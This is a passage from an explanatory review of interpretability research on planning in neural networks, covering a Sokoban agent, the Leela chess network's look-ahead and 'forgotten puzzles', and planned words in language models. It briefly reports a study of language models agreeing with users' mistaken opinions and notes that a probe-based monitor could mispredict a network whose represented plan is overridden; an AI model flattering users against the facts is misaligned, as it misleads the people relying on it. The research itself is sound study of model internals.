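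The failure to find simultaneous plans may be due partly to the probe, which gives each square a single answer and so cannot show two routes that leave the same square in different directions. The 2025 analysis found such routes in the separate path channels, and also found the pruning and competition that remove the losing routes. It did not find a comparison of the routes' expected rewards.

The network's behaviour gives two more reasons to doubt that it searches over complete solutions. Search algorithms improve as they evaluate more plans, but on medium levels the DRC's gains stop after about six thinking steps. Guez and colleagues also compared their networks with an explicit tree search guided by a small DRC. The search solved 94% of hard levels in ten hours of computing, while their best DRC without a search solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The tree search could use much more time to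 solve more levels, which the network apparently cannot do.

The other reason is a level that the DRC never solves because it keeps pushing two boxes toward the same target. It pushes one box onto the target, pushes it off to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem from the 1970s that planners fail to solve if they complete one subgoal before considering the next. They report that such cases are rare and that the network usually handles the dependencies between boxes. But a search that compared the final boards of complete plans would immediately reject any plan that put both boxes on one target.

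The Sokoban network searches in a limited sense, since it extends several routes for a box and keeps one. It only partly meets the 2024 definition, because it distinguishes blocked routes from open ones but otherwise favours routes that connect early.

### Does the chess network search?

The dispute about Leela is over how far its tactics generalise. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the network has learned multi-move patterns. Its author first made the argument in comments on Jenner and colleagues' post announcing their paper, using the sacrifice on g6 as an example. If Black has a bishop on d2, it can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. A network that relies on patterns will sacrifice the knight anyway unless its training included this exception, whereas one that looks ahead could find the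 block and reject the sacrifice even if it had never seen this combination of pieces.

Jenner replied that there are many intermediate cases. A network might learn about the block only for a rook on h4, for any rook on the h-file, for rook checks in general, or for checks by other pieces too. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because some of its attention heads function similarly in a wide range of positions. The post's author would still call this pattern recognition built from general parts, since look-ahead should find even combinations unlike anything in the training games.

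The post tests the idea with Leela's second output, its estimated chance of winning. This estimate should be high if Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate. The author collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Such problems are usually unlike ordinary games and hard to solve by guessing. Removing those with altered rules and checking the solutions with a chess engine left 54,424. Only 1,895 of these had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates in fewer than ten moves by White.

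Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Overall, it solved longer mates more often than short ones. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move, whereas a person who had seen the mate would ignore the missing pieces.

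In the comments, Jenner suggested that the problems were too hard for Leela and that it often picked the right first move because the move looked natural, not because it had found the continuation. His team had excluded such cases by discarding every puzzle that a weak network could solve. The post's author had considered doing the same, but expected critics to object that the filter selects positions that this kind of network handles badly in general. Without the filter, a correct first move is poor evidence that Leela found the mate, so the low estimates do not contradict the results on the filtered puzzles.

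The comparison by length is also less informative than it seems. A mate in *n* takes 2*n* − 1 moves, counting both players' turns, so a mate in four takes seven, which is about as far ahead as Cruz could decode anything. Look-ahead limited to that range would help no more with a mate in five than with a mate in eight. And as the post acknowledges, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make inventive.

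The low winning estimates are harder to explain away, and they make it unlikely that Leela follows many of these lines to the end and recognises the final position as won. Leela learned to estimate its chances from the results of its games, where a side far behind in material must nearly always have lost. Its estimate could therefore stay low in a strange position even if a later move had influenced the choice of the first. But a forced mate wins the game regardless of material, so training should have taught the network to raise its estimate when it found one.

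The post concludes that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, though some look-ahead may contribute. Jenner thought "ruled out" was too strong for a test on one kind of problem. But he found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. In a comment under the announcement, he wrote that the mechanisms his team found seemed much less common in random positions. By the end of the exchange, neither side could name an experiment on which their predictions clearly differed. One proposal was to train a network to predict forced mates with one type of tactic left out, while still teaching it the moves of that tactic. A network that looks ahead should recognise the mate anyway. Jenner pointed out that a network might also do so without look-ahead,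 if predicting mates and predicting moves shared most of their computation.

This evidence does not settle whether Leela compares lines of play, which Jenner considers an important ingredient of search. He describes an alternative in which the network examines one promising line and, if that line fails, falls back on a move that looks safe, which would be look-ahead without search. Cruz's experiment with two good lines makes this alternative less likely for the few positions it covers, because follow-ups in both lines affected the output. The informal test that Jenner described to Filan also suggests that the alternative is less likely. Neither result shows that Leela assigns a value to each line and chooses the line with the higher value.

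Leela therefore meets the definition of look-ahead on tactical puzzles chosen to elicit it. It may represent two lines of play at once in some of them, but nobody has shown that it searches by the 2024 definition. Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes compares several future lines, though he describes his evidence as anecdotal.

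## Winning moves that Leela computes but does not play

The experiments on Leela's activations used puzzles that Leela solves, so the winning move and the move it played were always the same. Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) looked for puzzles where the two differ, and found thousands in which the winning move ranks first partway through the computation but a weaker move replaces it before the output.

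### Reading a move from every layer

The method is the logit lens, which researchers first used on language models. It applies the network's output calculation directly to the activations from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers after it. For Leela, this gives a probability for every legal move at every layer.

In most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so skipping the later layers just means leaving out their additions. Leela also rescales the total after every addition. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward step, which processes the numbers for each square separately. If *h* is the running total and *u* the addition at step *n*, then

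*h*ₙ = norm(2.34 *h*ₙ₋₁ + *u*ₙ),

where "norm" gives the numbers a standard average and spread, then applies learned scales and offsets. To read a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set *u* to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. They left out the learned offsets, because these are also contributions from later layers. Keeping the offsets changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

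Their lens has no trained parts. Another version, the tuned lens, adds a small translation at each layer, trained to make that layer's reading match the final output. That training would penalise the disagreements between layers that the team wanted to study.

A reading from layer 8 is the output Leela would give if the later layers contributed nothing. This never happens in normal use, so the reading is not a decision that Leela makes at layer 8. To check that the readings were meaningful, the team used them to choose moves in chess games against each other. The reading from the input had an Elo rating of 351, the one after layer 10 had 1082, and the one after layer 13 had 1670. The full network, which includes one more layer, had 2268. That last layer, where many winning moves disappear, therefore adds about 600 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% for the full network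 against the layer 13 reading.

### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the winning first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one of the paper's examples, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force mate on the next turn, but Leela moves the queen back to c8.

| Reading | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
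| After layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The first row shows a weakness in the definition. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and the winning move happens to be one of them. Early layers favor captures in general, so a puzzle can count as forgotten even if the only layer that ranked the right move first did so without look-ahead. The high value after layer 12 is more interesting, because look-ahead information has moved between squares by then.

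To collect forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues started from the same Lichess database as Jenner and colleagues and also removed puzzles that a weak network finds easy. They describe their filters as identical to the earlier ones, but list stricter thresholds. The weak network had to give less than 5% probability to the first move and more than 70% to the opponent's reply. They also required Leela to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves after the preceding moves had been played. This yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The condition on later moves ensures that Leela can finish the line after the sacrifice, but doesn't show that Leela represents those moves before the sacrifice.

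The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the filters favor sacrifices among solved puzzles too. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles without these filters, which allows a better comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones. Within the set of 8,648, Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which require very little look-ahead.

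### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

Leela might fail these puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead tests on them.

Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles. The target square of the 3rd move had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the effect declined after layer 11 as the information moved to the 1st move's square. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which the team attributes to the right move's already low probability. When choosing the altered boards, Jenner and colleagues had required the right move's probability to fall below 10%. In a forgotten puzzle it may already be below 10%, so the team instead required the move's log-odds to fall by at least 1.

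The attention weight in head L12H12 that links the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square also still mattered. Setting it to zero lowered the right move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, about the same share as in the original study. In 61.6% of them, zeroing this weight had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

In the forgotten puzzles, where Leela computes the winning first move but doesn't play it, probes read the 3rd move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves. The probes can read the winning line even though Leela's chosen first move usually leads to a different one. However, the experimenters had to tell the probe where the winning first move lands, because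 Leela's output no longer gives it.

By the team's criterion, which compares patching the 3rd move's square with patching a random one, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. These tests do not show that look-ahead caused the right move to rank first. To test that, the team took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the one weight in L12H12 displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the other weights in the head. Also removing a similar weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%.

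Sandmann and colleagues treat these percentages as lower bounds, because the information may reach the first move's square by other routes. That is reasonable, but in the remaining puzzles the right move may have led for simpler reasons, such as a preference for checks and captures. The evidence that Leela computed the solution by look-ahead and then discarded it is therefore strong for a substantial minority of these puzzles and only suggestive for the rest.

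The readings also show where Leela loses the right move. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so only the last feed-forward step can displace it. Just before that attention step, after layer 13, it ranks first in only 43.7%. If both figures describe the same puzzles, the attention step returns the right move to first place in at least 19.7% of them, and the feed-forward step then displaces it again.

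### Low winning estimates

Forgotten puzzles also affect the argument of *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which inferred from Leela's low estimates of its winning chances that it had rarely calculated the mate. Sandmann and colleagues found that these estimates averaged 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. But after they played the winning move, the average for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. In the example with the queen, the estimate rose from 1.4% to 99.8%.

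Reinforcement learning theory offers an explanation. The value *V* of a position under a policy π is an average over the moves that the policy might play:

*V*(now) = Σ π(*m*) *V*(after *m*).

On forgotten puzzles, the right side of this equation is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The estimate is low largely because Leela is unlikely to play the winning move, so Leela could still have computed the solution and then discarded it.

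This weakens the post's inference but does not refute its conclusion. Leela ranked the winning move first in the problems that the post counted as solved. By the same formula, the estimate should be high if that move had most of the probability and Leela evaluated the resulting position as won. Applying the formula to the post's problems would show which of these conditions failed.

### A preference for safe play

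Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine from 2016. Each term *c* scores one feature of a position, such as the safety of a king. A layer's preference for that feature is the average change it would produce by playing according to its move probabilities:

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(now)].

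If a layer gives 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 units and 20% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 8 − 4 = 4 units. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the preference for protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats rose in the late layers, while the preference for creating threats and exposing the opposing king fell.

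That trend comes from ordinary positions and doesn't show why Leela fails particular puzzles, so the team steered the network. For each feature and layer, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the full network's preference for the feature, averaged over positions and squares. They then added or subtracted this direction at all 64 squares. The best result came from weakening Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, with the change applied after layer 13.

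On the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The strength of the change was chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other. Random directions had much less effect. At a fixed strength, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger filtered set, which was not used to choose the setting.

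With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the unfiltered puzzles for which no layer had found the solution, so the recovery rate alone does not prove that steering makes Leela play solutions it had already computed. Puzzles often reward a sacrifice, so a network that sacrifices more readily should do better on them whether or not it has looked ahead. The net gain of 390 puzzles is also weak evidence of how the steered network would play in whole games, where most sacrifices are bad.

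Another experiment better supports the team's explanation. Steering the network after layer 2 toward exposing the opposing king worked almost as well, although the network then failed more of the puzzles it had previously solved (186). In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the middle layers' readings hardly changed, and about three quarters of the right move's gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. The early change therefore acted mainly by weakening the late override. A more direct test would be to steer the network while removing the look-ahead weights. If steering releases a solution found by look-ahead, it should then recover far fewer puzzles.

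The team also considered whether the safety terms just identify checks, captures and sacrifices. Features that identify such moves well tended to steer better, but three of the four safety features steered better than this trend predicts. "Safe play" is still the researchers' description of the preference. They give no precise account of how the last layers implement it, and their Stockfish terms evaluate a position only one move ahead.

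### The training target

The search that Leela's policy learned to imitate might have recommended the safe moves. If so, the network would be playing as it was trained to, and the error would be in the training target.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the original training search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had generated Leela's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have pushed Leela strongly toward the solution. The failure therefore comes from what the network learned rather than from the training target.

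Training can still produce such a network because it adjusts one set of weights to do well on average over the positions it uses, which probably never included these exact ones. The last layer raises the cross-entropy, the measure of error that training reduces, from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. The team sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right, which exaggerates this contrast. But the gain of 600 Elo points shows that the last layer helps in ordinary play, and a bias against sacrifices could contribute to that gain.

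In competition, Leela's search corrects most of these errors. When it searches only eight positions, the engine plays the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 800 positions it does so in 97.8%. A network that acts without such a search has no comparable way to correct its errors.

### Plans that do not control the output

The team found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal experiments on only one. They say they cannot tell whether the override depends on chess, on Leela's unusual way of rescaling its activations, or on something more general.

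Researchers have found similar results in language models, though for answers rather than plans. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested a small Llama model on a classification task where the example labels in the prompt could mislead it. The logit lens recovered the correct answer almost every time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. Accuracy fell to 49% even in the control condition, so the lens alone would be weak evidence. However, patching also located the override in the upper layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found a closer parallel to Leela in models that count the characters in a word. Probes could decode the count, and most of its suppression came from the last feed-forward step, with little from the last attention heads.

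This pattern does not appear in every model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studied models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In two smaller models, the preference for the correct answer peaked before the last layer and then weakened, but in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it grew all the way to the output.

Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a represented plan can affect the network's output without determining its move. In the example with the queen, removing the L12H12 weight lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. That is a log-odds reduction of 1.79, close to the average patching effect in solved puzzles. Yet Leela chooses another move over the capture whether or not the weight is removed. To show that a plan controls the choice, experimenters also have to report how often the intervention changes the chosen action, as the Sokoban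 steering experiments did.

The labels used to train a probe can also hide overridden plans. The Sokoban labels came from the agent's later moves, so if the network had represented a plan and then abandoned it, a probe that detected the plan would have been marked wrong. The chess probes were trained on the winning line and could detect it even in puzzles where Leela plays something else. A monitor built like the chess probes would mispredict Leela's next move in every forgotten puzzle, and in most of them it would do so even if it read the activations just before the last feed-forward step.

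A network that plays a wrong move may still have computed the right one. Someone using only behavioural tests would classify the missed mates in two as failures of look-ahead, even though look-ahead information is present in most of the forgotten puzzles that the team could test. But anyone who claims that a network had a plan and discarded it needs evidence from inside the network, such as the puzzles in which removing one or two weights stops the winning move from ranking first before the last layer.

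## Planned words and tracked states in language models

Two findings about language models resemble parts of the game results. Some models represent a word well before they write it, and choose the words in between to lead up to it. Others, trained on written records of games, track the state of a board that is not in their input. Planning over outcomes requires a represented later state and a choice that depends on it. The work on planned words provides evidence about the choice, and the work on boards about the state.

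### A rhyme selected before the line

In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". A model could produce such a line by choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or by selecting "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads to it.

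The team traced which *features* contributed to the word "rabbit". Features are directions in the activations that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept. An important group was active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In this group, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and these features later made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

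When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which changed the last word only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and without them the model used wording that suited "habit".

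The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the model had originally rhymed "gentle light" at the end of the first line with "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the new ending but no longer rhymes.

The chess experiments only removed information about a later move. In the poem experiments, the team inserted a new later word and the model built a line toward it, so on this point the causal evidence for planned text is stronger than the evidence for look-ahead in Leela. Some of the adaptation could have a simpler cause, though, because a "rabbit" feature may favor words associated with rabbits throughout the line. One of the altered lines, for example, has pages that "hop and bounce". The effect on "like" is better evidence of preparation,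 because that word has no special connection with rabbits. The team also found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it examined, and could not tell whether the model had improvised the others or the method had missed the features.

This is planning over text in the full sense, since the model chooses "like" based on a word it will write later. But the plan covers only how the line ends. The experiment provides no evidence that the model represents any effect of the finished poem, such as a reader's amusement.

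### Information that is useful now and later

Before the rhyme experiment, researchers knew that a probe could predict some later words from a language model's activations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes information to help predict a later word, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next word also happen to help with later ones. For example, a model reading a recipe might represent "baking" because it helps predict "oven", and the same feature would also help predict "degrees" a few words later.

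The two explanations correspond to different parts of the training signal. Write θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, and ℓⱼ for its error in predicting the word after position *j*. Later positions can read the activations at earlier ones, so θᵢ affects the error at position *i* and at every position after it. The total gradient is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction of the next word, and those with *j* > *i* encourage preparation for later words. Wu and colleagues trained models without the *j* > *i* terms, which they called *myopic* training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training has not shaped them to help predict later words. The resulting loss in performance, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps.

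They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position *n*, a small transformer receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch *z*ₙ, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ Σ sin(10 *x*ₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − *z*ₙ) *x*ₙ,

with the sum over the ten previous numbers. The present answer never uses sin(10 *x*ₙ), but later answers may, so it pays to compute this value as soon as *x*ₙ arrives and store it. With *p* at 0.3, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed the sine in advance. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task demands it.

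The benefit was much smaller in ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current word scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the reduction in error from seeing earlier words. The 0.12 gap between normal and myopic training means that the myopic model gave the correct next word about 11% less probability on average. In the Pythia models, pre-caching became more important with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

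In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with an error of 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training. Size alone evidently does not determine how much a model gains from preparation. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, so the stories apparently require pre-caching for something other than syntax.

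They also looked for pre-caching in Gemma 2 2B, an existing language model that was too large to retrain. They removed one feature *w* at a position *i* and measured the change *d* in the model's predictions at each later point. The ratio

*Q*(*w*) = Σⱼ>ᵢ₊₁ *d*ⱼ / *d*ᵢ₊₁

is high if the feature mainly affects words after the next one. If pre-caching were responsible for the predictability of later words, a simple predictor of those words should rely mostly on features with high *Q*. For words up to five tokens further ahead, Rofin and colleagues found the opposite tendency, and they regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

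That conclusion is reasonable for general text, but it has little bearing on the rhyme experiment, because a correlation over all of a model's features is weak evidence about a few that matter only at the end of a line of verse. The breadcrumbs account also explains how a feature arises in training, whereas suppressing "rabbit" tests how the model uses it. Even if training had created the "rabbit" feature because it helps to predict the first word of the next line, removing it would still change the ending. The account is a much greater problem for studies that only decode later text.

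In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a paragraph break, inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt, and let the copy write the next paragraph. The copy's paragraphs scored 0.43 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.20 for paragraphs written from the blank prompt alone and 0.50 when the prompt included the original's first five tokens. A trained linear map from the activations to the next paragraph scored 0.55. The activations at the break therefore contain roughly as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do. In Gemma-2-9B, similar tests found little information about the next paragraph's topic in the tokens before the break (0.12) and much more at the break itself (0.48), which suggests that the model does not prepare a paragraph far in advance.

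Pochinkov and colleagues count as planning any information about later text that can be decoded before the model writes it. In one of their experiments, which tested the contribution of different layers, the prompt had already told the model to write its second paragraph about monster trucks or a kidney disease. Activations at the paragraph break that point to monster trucks might reflect an instruction the model has looked up. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give a simpler counterexample to the decoding criterion, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no plan.

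### Carrying a word forward and preparing for it

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a word or concept has two causal effects. In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later, after at least one other token. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that let the planned word or concept fit.

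Their simplest task requires planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after that is "accountant". They analysed the features of five sizes of Qwen-3. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always wrote "a".

In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active on the word "is". Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to predict "an" where it was correct. When the model had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The edits had little effect where "a" was correct, probably because the model predicts "a" by default, without relying on the later word.

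The "accountant" features might have raised the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed, which left only direct effects. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

Another of their tasks comes closer to representing a state. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" calls for "is", because one dog remains. The model has to work out the result of the event and use it to choose the verb. This is still planning over text, because the number of dogs is already fixed by the prompt and the output only has to agree with it. In planning over outcomes, different outputs would lead to different numbers of dogs. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often work out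 the number but failed to use it to choose the verb, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen-3 models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a strict rhyme about 60% of the time. Its features showed that it planned little. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. A model can rhyme quite well this way without choosing a word in advance.

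The researchers then replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. In the larger models, the second line ended in the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning of a sound. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the second line written under this edit and the model's original second line, then had the model finish each one with the new rhyme still imposed. If the model had written the edited line to prepare for the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish, but the success rates were about the same.

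The models showed a few signs of preparation over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word such as "night" became active before a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during ordinary stories, the models often wrote the word, and larger models were more likely to write a suitable phrase around it.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

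Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into criteria that a partly automatic procedure can apply to any prompt. A feature counts as part of a plan if it passes two tests:

- *Future-token encoding*: when the model's output calculation is applied to the feature's direction, a word that the model will write later is among the top results.
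- *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

If a feature passes the first test but affects the later word only just before the model writes it, the researchers classify it as improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later word already appears in the prompt or if the edit makes the model write nonsense.

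Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed both tests. Features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion combined to produce "habit", and they affected that word only at the last step. A small model can therefore improvise a rhyme of similar quality to the one Haiku plans for the same couplet, so the rhyme itself is not evidence of planning.

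The same model gave mixed results on short Python problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python requires an instruction ending in "x[1]". A feature for the "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In other places, sometimes just one token later, the model improvised rather than planned. The version of Gemma without instruction training also planned, but solved fewer of the problems that involved planning.

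Another example shows that the criteria can be too generous. For a program that computes tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to write a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the problem statement, at the model's first layer. A language model's activations at a given word depend only on that word and the ones before it. If the statement names the type of number after "find", the activations at "find" could not contain information about which formula the program would need. The feature at "find" might promote the digit for some unrelated reason, and subtracting it might disturb the program enough to remove the "2".

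In the code example, the comma is the right choice because the finished program will put the list in the required order when it runs. The experiment found a representation of the later token "1" but did not test for a representation of the sorted list. The model may therefore have represented what the program would do, or only how such programs usually continue.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In Haiku, the planned word was represented at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether this also holds for openly available models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at each position. In the largest model of each family, probes on the line break did clearly better than probes on the words that followed. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from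 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. On ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency.

Activation patching gave a very different result from the probes. The researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that called for another rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the model switched in 63% of attempts when they patched the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was close to zero at every layer, even though the probes had done well on both models. Patching the last word of the first line worked in all three models, but in Gemma it stopped working after about layer 30, where patching the line break became effective instead.

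This is a clear example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lacks a mechanism that the much smaller Gemma has, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model has it. The 63% estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 attempts each, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%.

Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them attend almost exclusively to the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui recorded what the heads would output if only that word came from the other couplet, then inserted this output at the line break. The model switched rhymes in 57% of attempts, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. These heads resemble Leela's L12H12, but L12H12 carries information about a future move, while Gemma's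 heads carry the sound of a word already in the text.

Qwen and Llama may still plan their rhymes despite the near-zero results, because a model could store its plan on the last word of the first line and use it from there while writing. Patching that word would then change the rhyme, but it would also do so if the model only retrieved the sound on reaching the end of the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar experiments that edited a single token near the end of the prompt, on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from four related families. Ma and Rui report that in most of the models the edit worked on the last word but not on the line break. Telling planning from late retrieval requires testing whether the words in the middle of the line prepare for the rhyme. Haiku passed such a test and Qwen-3 mostly failed it, while the patching rates for Gemma-3-27B count only how the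 line ends.

### Paths through a graph

In all these tasks the planned item is a word or sound in a text that describes nothing the model can act on. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used a task in which words name places. They trained small transformers, with the design of the smallest GPT-3, to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and the model writes the points along a route from start to goal. The numbers have no meaning apart from their connections, so the model cannot rely on associations between words.

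They did not train probes for particular facts. They compressed the activations for the whole prompt into one of a limited set of codes, did the same for the state from which the model chooses each later token, and measured how much one code reveals about the other. This quantity is the mutual information,

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ],

which is zero if the two are independent. The researchers use it only to compare positions within one task, because its absolute size depends on the compression.

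When the same kind of model wrote sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt activations gave the most information about the next token, and only about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. On routes of four points, the activations gave more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backward from the goal, as a person might. The horizon thus depends on the task, as expected if models prepare only as far ahead as training rewards them for doing.

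Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, none of which shared any points, so the puzzles could test whether the model represented alternatives to the route it wrote. On short routes, when the model wrote one correct answer, its earlier activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy, and it solved 92% of the puzzles. On routes of six points, the ratio was only 1.45 and the model solved 60%. A model trained to predict several tokens at once did better on the long routes, with a ratio of 1.82 and 85% solved.

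This resembles the competing routes in the Sokoban network's path channels, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on their models. The list of connections determines both correct routes. A model might compute that several points lie between start and goal without comparing the routes or using the route it does not write.

If later experiments find a causal role for them, these representations would be easier to interpret than those for the rhyme, because writing "17" in the puzzle moves the route to point 17. A planned token is therefore also a planned position, as in chess. For the same reason, such a result would provide little evidence about a model whose words don't always determine their consequences.

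### Boards reconstructed from lists of moves

Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on records of the board game Othello. The records listed moves but not board positions, and the model was trained only to predict the next move, yet its activations contained the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes could read the board state and that editing this representation changed the model's predictions. Karvonen (2024) found a board representation in a model trained on records of chess games, along with an estimate of the players' skill, which helps predict their moves.

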